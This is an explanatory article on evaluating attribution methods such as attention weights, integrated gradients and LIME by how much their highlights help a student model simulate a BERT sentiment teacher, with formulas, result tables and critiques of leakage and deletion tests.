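# Ranking attribution methods by how much they help a student model predict its teacher

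## How a student model's gain is used to rank attribution methods

An attribution method scores each part of a trained model's input by its importance to the model's output. For a text classifier, the parts are tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits a text into before the model processes it. If a classifier of movie reviews labels a review negative, an attribution method might give its highest scores to "poorly acted" and "slow-moving". Engineers use such scores to look for faults in a model, and companies can show them to users as the reason for a decision. Both uses depend on the high-scoring words being the ones the model relied on. This is hard to check because there is normally no record of the model's true reasons to compare the scores with.

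The many attribution methods disagree with each other. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured this disagreement in *Evaluating Explanations*. They ran seven common methods on one sentiment classifier, kept each method's highest-scoring 10% of tokens, and calculated the share of these tokens that each pair of methods had in common. Random picks would share 10%, so 0.10 in the table is chance level and 1.00 would be full agreement.

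| | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | LIME | DeepLIFT | Layer conductance | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.27 | | | | | |
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.11 | | | | |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.11 | | | |
| Layer conductance | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | | |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.49 | |
| Attention weights | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

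The average agreement over the 21 pairs of methods is 0.21. In a 300-token review, each method marks 30 tokens. LIME and integrated gradients agree on about five of these, compared with three expected by chance. Layer conductance and integrated gradients agree on about fifteen, for a mathematical reason shown in the formulas below. No other pair scores above 0.30.

One response is to choose an attribution method by axioms. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) did this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults of the attribution method from faults of the model and side effects of altering the input. They required a method to satisfy *sensitivity* (if an input differs from a neutral baseline in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score) and *implementation invariance* (two networks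 that compute the same function must get the same scores). With a few further axioms, integrated gradients is the only method left. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such results, points out that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path of integration in advance. The proofs therefore don't show that integrated gradients is better than LIME or attention weights.

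Another way to test an attribution method is to delete tokens. The method marked the right tokens if the model's output drops when they are removed (*comprehensiveness*) and changes little when only they are kept (*sufficiency*). These tests are still widely used. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, applied them to nine combinations of a clinical model and a task. Integrated gradients beat LIME in all nine, while DeepLIFT did worse than randomly chosen features in three. But text with tokens missing is unlike the model's training data, so the output may drop because the text is odd rather than because important words are gone.

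### Teacher, student and gain

Pruthi and colleagues start from a view they take from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, that people explain their decisions so that others can anticipate future ones. They give the example of an applicant to a graduate program, who can form some idea of how the admissions committee will treat a new application by studying past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also gives a good reason for each past decision, the applicant should predict better. A form letter about the large number of applications would not help.

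In the machine version the committee is a trained model, the *teacher* T, which computes a function $f_T$. The applicant is a second model, the *student* S. The student trains on n inputs together with the teacher's outputs for them,

$$\hat D = \{(x_1,\hat y_1),\dots,(x_n,\hat y_n)\}, \qquad \hat y_i = f_T(x_i),$$

where n is the *training budget*. The true labels play no part. If the teacher mistakes a sarcastic review for a positive one, "positive" is what the student has to learn. A second copy of the student trains on the same inputs and outputs with an explanation $e_T(x_i)$ added to each:

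$$\hat E = \{(x_1,e_T(x_1),\hat y_1),\dots,(x_n,e_T(x_n),\hat y_n)\}.$$

Both copies then face unseen inputs without explanations. *Simulation accuracy* is the share of those inputs on which student and teacher give the same output,

$$A(f_S,f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\big],$$

and the *simulation gain* of an attribution method is the difference that its explanations make:

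$$\text{gain} = A(f_{S,\hat E},f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat D},f_T).$$

The student trained on $\hat D$ is the *no-explanation control*. Without it, the raw accuracies would overstate how much every method helps, because a student can predict many of the teacher's answers without explanations. Suppose the teacher classifies the sentiment of 90% of movie reviews correctly. A student that classified every review correctly, but had learned nothing specific to this teacher, would agree with it on 90% of them.

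With enough examples and capacity, a student could learn to copy the teacher from its outputs alone, and every method's gain would shrink toward zero. Explanations can therefore help only when the student is limited in some way. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), which restates the measure in its own notation, describes the student as constrained, for example because it is a smaller model than the teacher or has only part of the teacher's training data.

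The definition would allow an "explanation" consisting of all the teacher's weights, which would let the student copy the teacher perfectly without helping people understand it. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by admitting only explanations in a form that people can read, such as highlighted words, and by using some students whose architecture differs from the teacher's, so that copied weights would be useless. Using varied students also helps because the gain depends on the student, how it is trained and the number of training examples. Ideally one would average the gain over a whole distribution of students, but the experiments use only a handful.

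### Why explanations stop at the end of training

It would be simpler to hand the student the explanation along with each test input and see whether it guesses the teacher's output. Earlier work did so. In the communication game of Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, an explainer picks a few words from a text and passes them to a "layperson", a simple linear model that has to recover the classifier's decision from those words. The score is the communication success rate,

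$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big\{C(x_n)=L(E(x_n,C(x_n)))\big\},$$

with C the classifier, E the explainer and L the layperson. The formula shows the weak point: the explainer's input includes $C(x_n)$, the very thing that the layperson has to guess. An explainer could pass on a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one, and the pair would get a perfect score. This is *leakage*: an explanation gives away the output without telling anything about how the teacher reached it. Treviso and Martins knew of the danger. When they trained explainer and layperson together, they banned very common words from the messages and hid the classifier's decision from the explainer most of the time, so that by the end of training it had access with a probability of only 20%. Fernandes and colleagues, two of whom are Treviso and Martins themselves, report that optimizing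 for this kind of success sometimes still produced explainers that selected only punctuation or filler words.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept explanations at test time and tried to correct for the leak. Their subject was explanations in free text. They trained an observer model to predict the output $\hat y$ from the input x and the explanation $\hat e$, and also checked whether it could do so from the explanation alone. If it could, the example counted as leaking. Within the leaking group ($k=1$) and the nonleaking group ($k=0$) they computed how much the explanation added to the input, and then took the plain average of the two:

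$$\text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\ \text{in group}\ k}\big(c_i^{\text{both}}-c_i^{\text{input}}\big), \qquad \text{LAS}=\frac{\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1}{2}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples in group k. The term $c_i^{\text{both}}$ is 1 if the observer correctly predicts the output of example i from the input and explanation together, and 0 otherwise; $c_i^{\text{input}}$ is the same for the input alone. They argue that leaking is not a flaw in itself, since a good reason often implies its conclusion, and explanations written by people leaked the answer in about 85% of cases on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% on a set of sentence pairs. But the correction fails if every explanation leaks, because the nonleaking group is then empty and the score is undefined. Pruthi and colleagues object that if all but one leak, explanations that only encode the label can still score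 high.

Their own test case is a *trivial explanation* that encodes the label by position. It marks the first 10% of the tokens for a positive review and the next 10% for a negative one. Anyone who gets these marks at test time can work out the teacher's output without reading the review.

Marks that merely encode the teacher's output lose their value when students see explanations only during training. Each training example already includes that output, so the marks add nothing. At test time there are no marks to decode, and a student that had learned where they usually fall would need to know the label to know where to look. Pruthi and colleagues tested this trivial explanation alongside the real methods as a check, and most students trained with it did no better than the control.

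### Seven ways to score a token

The methods in the table use different information from the teacher. In the formulas, $x_i$ is the embedding of token i, the list of several hundred numbers the network uses to represent it, and $a_i$ is the token's score. F(x) is the teacher's output for the class it predicted, usually a probability or its logarithm.

*Attention weights* are a by-product of the teacher's own computation. In a transformer, the network type behind most current language models, each layer has several attention heads, and each head decides how much every position draws from every other. It compares a query vector q from the receiving position with key vectors K from all positions, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. Averaged over H heads, the score is

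$$a_i=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{softmax}_i\big(q^h(K^h)^\top\big).$$

Fernandes and colleagues point to two choices this formula leaves open: whose query to use (that of a special classification token, or the average over all tokens) and which heads to include. Large models have hundreds of heads or more. "Attention" is therefore a family of explanations, and some can be much better than others. There is also a standing doubt about whether these explanations are faithful, because a weight measures how much a head took from a position but not what later layers did with it.

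The *gradient norm* asks how strongly the output would react if the token's embedding moved a little:

$$a_i=\left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert_2 .$$

The idea comes from image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, noted that in a linear model the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, with the derivatives as its weights. A pixel with a large derivative needs only a small change to move the class score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. The reasoning is weaker for text, because a word can only be replaced by another word, not changed slightly.

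*Gradient × input* multiplies the derivative by the embedding itself:

$$a_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

The score now has a sign, so a token can count for the prediction or against it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, observe that the score compares x with an all-zero input, using the slope at x to estimate how much the output would change if the embedding went to zero. The slope at a single point can give a poor estimate. Their example is a unit that outputs zero until its input passes 10 and then rises with slope 1. Just above 10, the output is barely above zero, but gradient × input gives the input a score slightly above 10.

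*Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at one point by the average slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input. For text the baseline is usually an all-zero embedding. For each dimension j of the input,

$$\text{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha,$$

and adding up the dimensions of one embedding gives the token's score. The scores of all tokens sum exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Pruthi and colleagues used 50, which makes the method some fifty times as costly as a plain gradient. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, still use it and gradient × input as baselines for language models, with the warning that gradient methods can miss computations that do affect the output.

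*DeepLIFT*, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, also compares the input with a reference but avoids the many steps. It runs the network once on the input and once on the reference, and records for every neuron the difference Δ between the two activations. For a nonlinear unit with input u and output v it uses the ratio of differences where ordinary backpropagation would use the derivative, and it multiplies these ratios backward through the layers in the manner of the chain rule:

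$$m_{\Delta u\Delta v}=\frac{\Delta v}{\Delta u},\qquad m_{\Delta x_j\Delta F}=\sum_{u} m_{\Delta x_j\Delta u}\,m_{\Delta u\Delta F},\qquad C_j=\Delta x_j\, m_{\Delta x_j\Delta F}.$$

The contributions $C_j$ again sum to the difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

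*Layer conductance* was designed for neurons inside the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, take the formula for integrated gradients and split it, by the chain rule, into the portions that flow through each hidden neuron y:

$$\text{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_j (x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

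Pruthi and colleagues applied this formula to the teacher's first layer and aggregated the results to get token scores. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that the formula is equivalent to integrating gradients along a path through the hidden layer instead of the input. The two methods that agree on 49% of their tokens therefore perform nearly the same calculation one layer apart, and it is surprising that a single layer changes about half of the picks.

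*LIME* alone treats the teacher as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random words from the text, record the teacher's output on each mutilated copy z, and fit a linear model g to the results. Its inputs z′ are ones and zeros for the presence and absence of each word, and copies close to the original count for more:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(F(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

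subject to a limit on the number of nonzero weights. D is a distance between texts, σ sets how quickly the influence of distant copies fades, and the weight $w_i$ is the word's score. Much depends on the number of copies. Pruthi and colleagues drew twice as many as the text has tokens, so 600 for a review of 300 tokens. Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 when they report the method's running time. Six hundred noisy observations are not many from which to pick out 30 words among 300, and LIME's low overlap with everything else in the table may owe something to that.

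### A saturated input

The case that most clearly separates these formulas is *saturation*: the evidence for an output is so strong that a little more or less of it changes nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of one variable that shows it,

$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x),$$

where ReLU(u) is u for positive u and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from f(0) = 0 with slope 1, reaches f(1) = 1 and stays there. Take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input. The output has gone from 0 to 1, and x is the only thing that could have caused it, so a sensible method should give x a score of 1.

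At x = 2 the function is flat. The derivative is 0, so the gradient norm is 0, and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods find no importance in the sole cause of the output. For integrated gradients the points on the line are 2α, with slope 1 as long as α is below ½ and slope 0 after that:

$$\text{IG}(2)=(2-0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha=2\times\tfrac12=1.$$

DeepLIFT reaches the same value by another route. Write u = 1 − x and v = ReLU(u). Between baseline and input, u falls from 1 to −1 and v falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio for the ReLU is (−1)/(−2) = ½. The steps from x to u and from v to f each contribute a factor of −1. The product is ½, and multiplied by the change in x, which is 2, it gives 1. Layer conductance for the hidden unit u is also 1, because everything passes through that unit. A LIME-style deletion sets x back to 0, sees the output fall to 0, and assigns a weight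 of 1. (Attention weights have no place here, as the function has no attention.)

The number of integration points matters even in this simple case. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.1 to 1.0, only the first four lie strictly on the slope. If the software counts the derivative at the kink as 0, the sum is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 50 points, it is 0.96.

Movie reviews can saturate in a similar way. A review that contains both "superb" and "brilliant" might be clearly positive with either word alone. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network with the same property, whose output is the smaller of 1 and $i_1+i_2$. At $i_1=i_2=1$, both gradients are 0 and removing only one input doesn't change the output, so the gradient method and deleting one input at a time both give each input a score of 0. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each input ½. LIME also gives both a positive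 weight, provided that some of its random copies lack both words.

This gives a reason to expect that plain gradients will do worst on the reviews the teacher is most certain about, but it doesn't prove that integrated gradients will help a student more on real text.

### Teaching with highlighted tokens

The seven methods produce scores on different scales. Attention weights are positive and sum to one, integrated gradients can be negative and sum to a change in output, and LIME gives most words a score of zero. Pruthi and colleagues make the scores comparable by *top-k% highlighting*. They sort the tokens by score, keep the top k%, and give the student only a list of ones and zeros, with $e_j=1$ if token j was kept. With k at 10, a review of 300 tokens has 30 marked tokens whichever method is used, so no method can rank higher by giving the student more information. But the student can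 no longer distinguish the highest-scoring token from the thirtieth, so a method that is good at capturing fine differences in importance loses that advantage. Fernandes and colleagues skip this step and pass on the whole distribution of scores, which they suggest may be one reason their results differ.

The student still has to learn something from the marks, and for text classification there are two ways to arrange it. *Attention regularization* pulls the student's attention toward the marked tokens. One turns the marks into a distribution $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$, uniform over the marked tokens and close to zero elsewhere, and adds to the student's ordinary loss a penalty for departing from it:

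$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(\hat y_i\mid x_i;\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{KL}\big(\alpha_{\text{exp}}^{(i)}\,\Vert\,\alpha_{\text{student}}^{(i)}\big).$$

Here θ stands for the student's parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For transformer students, $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ is the attention from the classification token in the last layer, averaged over heads. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Pruthi and colleagues print the penalty with a minus sign, −λ KL, although they say the added term is there to reduce the divergence. Because training minimizes the loss, the minus sign would drive the student's attention away from the marks. Fernandes and colleagues write the corresponding term with a plus sign, which must be what both groups intend.

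With m marked tokens, and essentially no weight on the others, the divergence reduces to

$$\text{KL}=-\log m-\frac1m\sum_{j\ \text{marked}}\log\alpha_{\text{student},j}.$$

Suppose two of ten tokens are marked. A student that ignores the marks and spreads its attention evenly, 0.1 on each token, gets a penalty of log 5, or about 1.61. If it puts 0.4 on each marked token, the penalty falls to 0.22. But if it puts 0.79 on one marked token and 0.01 on the other, the penalty is 1.73, higher than for even attention. Because the penalty is large when any marked token gets very little attention, a method that marks a few irrelevant tokens along with the right ones may do real harm to a student taught this way.

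*Multitask learning* leaves the student's attention alone and gives it a second job. Besides the teacher's output, it has to predict which tokens carry marks:

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(\hat y_i\mid x_i;\theta)+\log p(e_i\mid x_i;\phi,\theta)\Big].$$

For the second term, Pruthi and colleagues add a conditional random field on top of the student. This sequence labeler decides whether each token is marked, taking the neighboring decisions into account. The parameters φ belong only to the labeler, but both tasks share the parameters θ, which make up the body of the network, so the marks can influence the classification through θ. The student gains if representations that help locate the marks also help predict the output. At test time, only its classification is evaluated.

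Of the two losses, attention regularization acts directly on attention weights, which are also the output of one of the seven methods. That method might therefore rank highest only because its format matches the loss. Multitask learning avoids this problem and also works for students without an attention mechanism, but it takes effect more slowly because the student has to learn the labeling task before it can benefit from it.

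Pruthi and colleagues first tested both losses on explanations they had good reason to trust, passages that human readers had highlighted in movie reviews as reasons for their verdicts. The teachers were people, and the student was BERT-base, a widely used transformer of moderate size. On 600 reviews, the student agreed with the human verdicts 75.5% of the time without the highlights and 81.5% with attention regularization, a gain of 6.0 points. On 1,200 reviews, the gain was 2.9 points. Multitask learning lowered agreement by 0.3 points at 600 reviews and raised it by 1.4 at 1,200. When they removed highlights at random, in steps from none to all, student performance fell as more were removed (a correlation of −0.72). The measure therefore responds to the quality of explanations, at least in this crude sense.

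The finding that highlights made by people helped a student learn people's verdicts also raises some concern. An accurate machine teacher usually agrees with those verdicts, so an attribution method that marked the words a person would mark could produce a gain by being plausible, without reflecting anything about the teacher's computation. The measure excludes marks that encode the label, but it cannot by itself exclude marks that help a student judge movie reviews in general. A gain shows that the marks are useful for predicting the teacher, and faithfulness to the teacher's computation is one possible reason.

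### From accuracies to ranks

An invented example shows the rest of the procedure. Two students, A and B, learn to simulate the same teacher, once without explanations and once with explanations from each of four attribution methods. Accuracies are in percent.

| Explanations in training | A: accuracy | A: gain | A: rank | B: accuracy | B: gain | B: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 80.0 | | | 70.0 | | |
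| Attention weights | 86.0 | +6.0 | 1 | 75.0 | +5.0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.0 | +4.0 | 2 | 76.0 | +6.0 | 1 |
| Gradient norm | 81.0 | +1.0 | 3 | 70.5 | +0.5 | 4 |
| LIME | 79.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 72.0 | +2.0 | 3 |

Subtracting the control takes the same number from every row in a column, so the order within the column stays the same. It also shows that student A did slightly worse with LIME's explanations than with none, and it makes the two students comparable. With attention weights, B reached only 75.0%, but its gain was nearly as large as A's.

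*Kendall's τ* measures how far two rankings agree. One goes through every pair of methods and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite order and n methods,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Four methods make six pairs. The rankings from students A and B differ on the order of two pairs (attention weights and integrated gradients, and gradient norm and LIME) and match on the other four, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings would give 1, reversed rankings would give −1, and unrelated rankings would give a value near 0.

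Both students rank attention weights and integrated gradients above the other two methods, so either ranking would lead someone to a similar choice of method, even though Kendall's τ between them is only 0.33. Kendall's τ counts a swap between two nearly equal methods the same as a swap between a good method and a useless one. Some swaps may also be noise. With 1,000 test inputs, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is more than the 1.0 point by which integrated gradients beats attention weights for student B.

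## Seven attribution methods compared on a movie-review classifier

Pruthi and colleagues ran this procedure in full on one teacher, a BERT-base model that labels movie reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on IMDb, a standard collection of 50,000 reviews split equally into training and test sets, and it classified 93.5% of the test reviews correctly. They then divided those test reviews into training, development and test sets for the students, so the students learned from reviews the teacher had not trained on, where it makes mistakes at its normal rate. The teacher would probably have made fewer mistakes on its own training reviews, and if it made none, its outputs would be the same as the true labels.

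The four students were BERT-base, the larger BERT-large, and two LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word (here in both directions). Only one LSTM had an attention layer on top, so the other could use only multitask learning. Students trained on 1,000 or 2,000 reviews with attention regularization, and on 4,000 or 8,000 with multitask learning. Pruthi and colleagues first released the results in 2020 and published them in a journal in 2022.

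### Accuracies and gains

The table gives simulation accuracy in percent at the larger of the two budgets, 2,000 reviews for attention regularization (AR) and 8,000 for multitask learning (MTL). All methods highlight 10% of the tokens. The last column is the average of the seven gains over the no-explanation control.

| Explanations in training | BERT-base, AR | BERT-large, AR | LSTM with attention, AR | BERT-base, MTL | BERT-large, MTL | LSTM with attention, MTL | LSTM, MTL | Average gain |
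|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 92.6 | 93.0 | 82.1 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 88.5 | 85.1 | |
| Attention weights | 95.2 | 95.4 | 84.6 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 89.8 | 88.3 | +2.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 94.4 | 85.5 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 87.3 | +1.4 |
| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 94.1 | 85.5 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 89.4 | 87.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 93.4 | 94.2 | 83.5 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 89.1 | 86.1 | +0.7 |
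| LIME | 92.6 | 93.1 | 83.7 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 89.1 | 87.1 | +0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 92.4 | 93.1 | 83.9 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 89.2 | 86.9 | +0.4 |
| Gradient × input | 92.2 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 88.8 | 85.8 | +0.4 |
| Random tokens | 92.4 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 88.5 | 86.4 | +0.1 |
| Trivial explanation | 88.3 | 92.7 | 72.4 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 | −2.1 |

Attention weights rank first in six of the seven columns, and their gain is statistically significant in all of them. The BERT-base student in the first column disagreed with the teacher on 7.4% of reviews without explanations and on 4.8% with attention's highlights, a reduction of about a third. Integrated gradients, layer conductance and DeepLIFT each raised this student's agreement with the teacher by about one point. LIME did not raise it, and the two plain gradient methods left it slightly below the control. Pruthi and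 colleagues conclude that attention and integrated gradients are the most effective methods and plain gradients and LIME the least. The order changes somewhat with the student and the budget.

With attention's highlights on 2,000 reviews, BERT-base reached 95.2%, a gain of 2.6 points. Without highlights, it reached only 94.9% even with 8,000 reviews.

Integrated gradients beats gradient × input by one point on average, as expected from the argument about saturated inputs. But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because DeepLIFT also handles saturated inputs and its average gain is only half that of integrated gradients.

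### Random, trivial and human highlights

Adding a second term to a student's loss can change how well it learns, regardless of what the highlights contain. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also trained students with random highlights, marking 10% of the tokens chosen at random in each review. With attention regularization and 2,000 reviews, these students scored within 0.2 points of the control.

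The formula for the penalty explains why random highlights do so little damage. In a review of T tokens, every token is equally likely to carry one of the m marks, so the average penalty over all possible draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}]=-\log m-\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log\alpha_{\text{student},j}.$$

It is lowest when the student spreads its attention evenly over the review, so random highlights push the student toward even attention, which is a mild handicap.

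The trivial explanation behaves differently. It marks the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one, so its marks always fall in the opening fifth. A student that spreads its attention evenly over the review incurs a penalty of log 10, or about 2.30. It can cut this to log 2, about 0.69, by attending only to the opening fifth, without knowing whether the review is positive. At test time it would still look mainly at the opening, where the reviewer may only be retelling the plot. This probably explains the loss of 4.3 points for BERT-base and 9.7 points for the LSTM with attention.

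So bad highlights can do real harm under attention regularization, which makes a gain of zero hard to interpret. LIME's 92.6% in the first column could mean that its highlights carried no useful information, or that useful and harmful highlights cancelled each other out.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested the measure on human highlights, which produced gains of 6.0 points at 600 reviews, 4.1 at 900 and 2.9 at 1,200. They added noise to these highlights only by removing good marks, not by replacing them with bad ones, so the correlation of −0.72 shows that students learn better from more good marks than from fewer. The random and trivial controls test whether the measure can tell good marks from bad ones.

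They repeated the check on question answering, with annotations that link a phrase in the question to the phrase in the passage that refers to the same thing, such as "mabel" to "Mabel Pines". The score was F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. At 500 examples, the control scored 28.9. Attention regularization, which uses only whether a token belongs to a link and not which phrases are linked, scored 31.2. A loss designed for these links, which pulls the student's attention from the question phrase to its partner in the passage, scored 37.3. The same explanations therefore raised F1 by 2.3 or 8.4 points, depending on how much of their information the loss could use. Links produced by a machine teacher also helped, but the gain shrank from 7.9 points at 250 examples to 2.9 at 4,000 and vanished at 16,000.

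It is less certain why students improve. They may be learning which words to rely on, but *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) casts doubt on this for classifiers trained on human highlights. Earlier analyses checked only the attribution that the loss directly shaped, which is bound to look better after training. Other attributions may show that the model satisfied the penalty while still relying on words outside the highlights. The paper concludes that researchers have overstated the link between this kind of training and reliance on plausible words. A student's gain is real either way, but it doesn't prove that the student now relies on the highlighted words.

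The choice of students may also have favored attention regularization. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares the same penalty with training a model to label the marked tokens. It suggests that the penalty may suit BERT-style models better than models such as GPT-Neo, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. Both BERT students and both LSTMs read in both directions.

### Attention taught through attention

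One could object that attention ranks first because its format matches the loss used in attention regularization. Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention weights also rank first with multitask learning. They especially emphasize the LSTM without an attention layer, which could not have copied the teacher's attention.

The table supports the first part of this reply more strongly than the paper points out. If the matching format explained the result, attention's lead over integrated gradients should shrink when the student switches from attention regularization to multitask learning. For BERT-base the lead only falls from 1.6 points to 1.4, and for BERT-large it stays at 1.0. For the LSTM with attention, the change is in the opposite direction, with attention 0.9 points behind integrated gradients under attention regularization and 0.5 points ahead under multitask learning. These results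 contradict the simple form of the objection, though the comparison is rough because the two losses had different budgets.

The argument from the LSTM without attention is weaker than it looks, because almost any highlights helped at 4,000 reviews, where the model had its largest gain from attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues cite that gain, 7.0 points, among their main results.

| Explanations in training | Accuracy at 4,000 | Gain at 4,000 | Lead over random at 4,000 | Gain at 8,000 | Lead over random at 8,000 |
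|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 71.1 | | | | |
| Random tokens | 75.8 | +4.7 | | +1.3 | |
| Trivial explanation | 77.4 | +6.3 | +1.6 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 74.8 | +3.7 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Gradient × input | 77.0 | +5.9 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| LIME | 77.1 | +6.0 | +1.3 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 77.3 | +6.2 | +1.5 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Attention weights | 78.1 | +7.0 | +2.3 | +3.2 | +1.9 |
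| Integrated gradients | 78.8 | +7.7 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| Layer conductance | 79.5 | +8.4 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +1.0 |

Random highlights account for two thirds of the 7.0 points. They contain no information about the teacher, so the labeling task itself must have helped this weak student. The trivial explanation did even better, with 6.3 points. To predict whether its marks fall in the first or the second tenth, the student has to work out whether the review is positive, so the second task may have helped by repeating the first.

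Random highlights are a fairer baseline for this student than no highlights. Attention weights beat random highlights by about two points at both 4,000 and 8,000 reviews, which shows that they can teach a student that has no attention to regularize. Attention weights don't clearly rank first, because layer conductance and integrated gradients both beat them at 4,000 reviews but trail them at 8,000.

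### Learning the teacher or learning the task

A more serious problem is that a student could agree with the teacher on most reviews without learning anything specific to it. A student that always gave the true sentiment would agree on 93.5% of reviews, disagreeing only on the 65 or so in 1,000 test reviews that the teacher mislabels.

In the first column of the main table, the control disagrees with the teacher on 74 reviews in 1,000. That falls to 66 with DeepLIFT's highlights, 65 with layer conductance and 64 with integrated gradients. Gains like these would be expected if the highlights had pointed out opinion words and so made the student better at judging movie reviews in general. The LSTMs never reach 90%, so all their gains could have the same explanation.

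The teacher made 65 mistakes, so a perfect judge of sentiment would disagree with it 65 times. Only attention weights bring the BERT-base student clearly below that number, to 48 disagreements. Every mistake the student did not repeat counts as a disagreement, so it must have repeated at least 65 − 48 = 17 of them. This student therefore learned to share some of the teacher's errors.

The student may not have learned these mistakes from the highlights. Some reviews, such as those that praise a movie sarcastically, mislead almost any classifier, and two BERT models are likely to misclassify the same ones. Trained on 8,000 reviews without explanations, BERT-base disagrees with the teacher on 51 in 1,000, so it repeats at least 14 of the teacher's mistakes. With attention's highlights, that minimum rises to 31. The increase suggests that the highlights pass on mistakes, but the control may have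 repeated many more than 14, with its own mistakes making up more of the 51 disagreements.

Reporting agreement separately for the reviews that the teacher gets wrong would settle the matter directly, but Pruthi and colleagues give only overall agreement for their model students. In a small study with crowdworkers as the students, they chose the reviews so that the teacher had misclassified half of them, because otherwise the workers could have done well just by judging the sentiment.

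In knowledge distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's outputs to become better at a task, and research shows that the student can improve at the task without closely matching the teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) calls a student's agreement with its teacher *fidelity* and its accuracy on new data *generalization*. Students often made very different predictions from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. When student and teacher shared one architecture, the student could generalize better because it failed to match the teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between fidelity and generalization in language models on reasoning tasks. An evaluation of explanations would therefore benefit from reporting both measures, since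 a method that raises accuracy on the true labels as much as agreement with the teacher has probably helped the student learn the task rather than the teacher's particular behavior.

Even a student that matched every one of its teacher's outputs might depend on different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models on yes/no questions about a passage by deleting one sentence at a time and recording the effect on each model. Every pair of models agreed less on which sentences mattered than on the answers. Median agreement was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words.

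### Deletion tests put LIME first

Deletion tests, the usual alternative to a student, put the methods in a different order. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, defined the two scores that have since become standard. Let F(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, e the highlighted tokens, and x∖e the text without them. Then

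$$\text{comprehensiveness}=F(x)-F(x\setminus e),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=F(x)-F(e).$$

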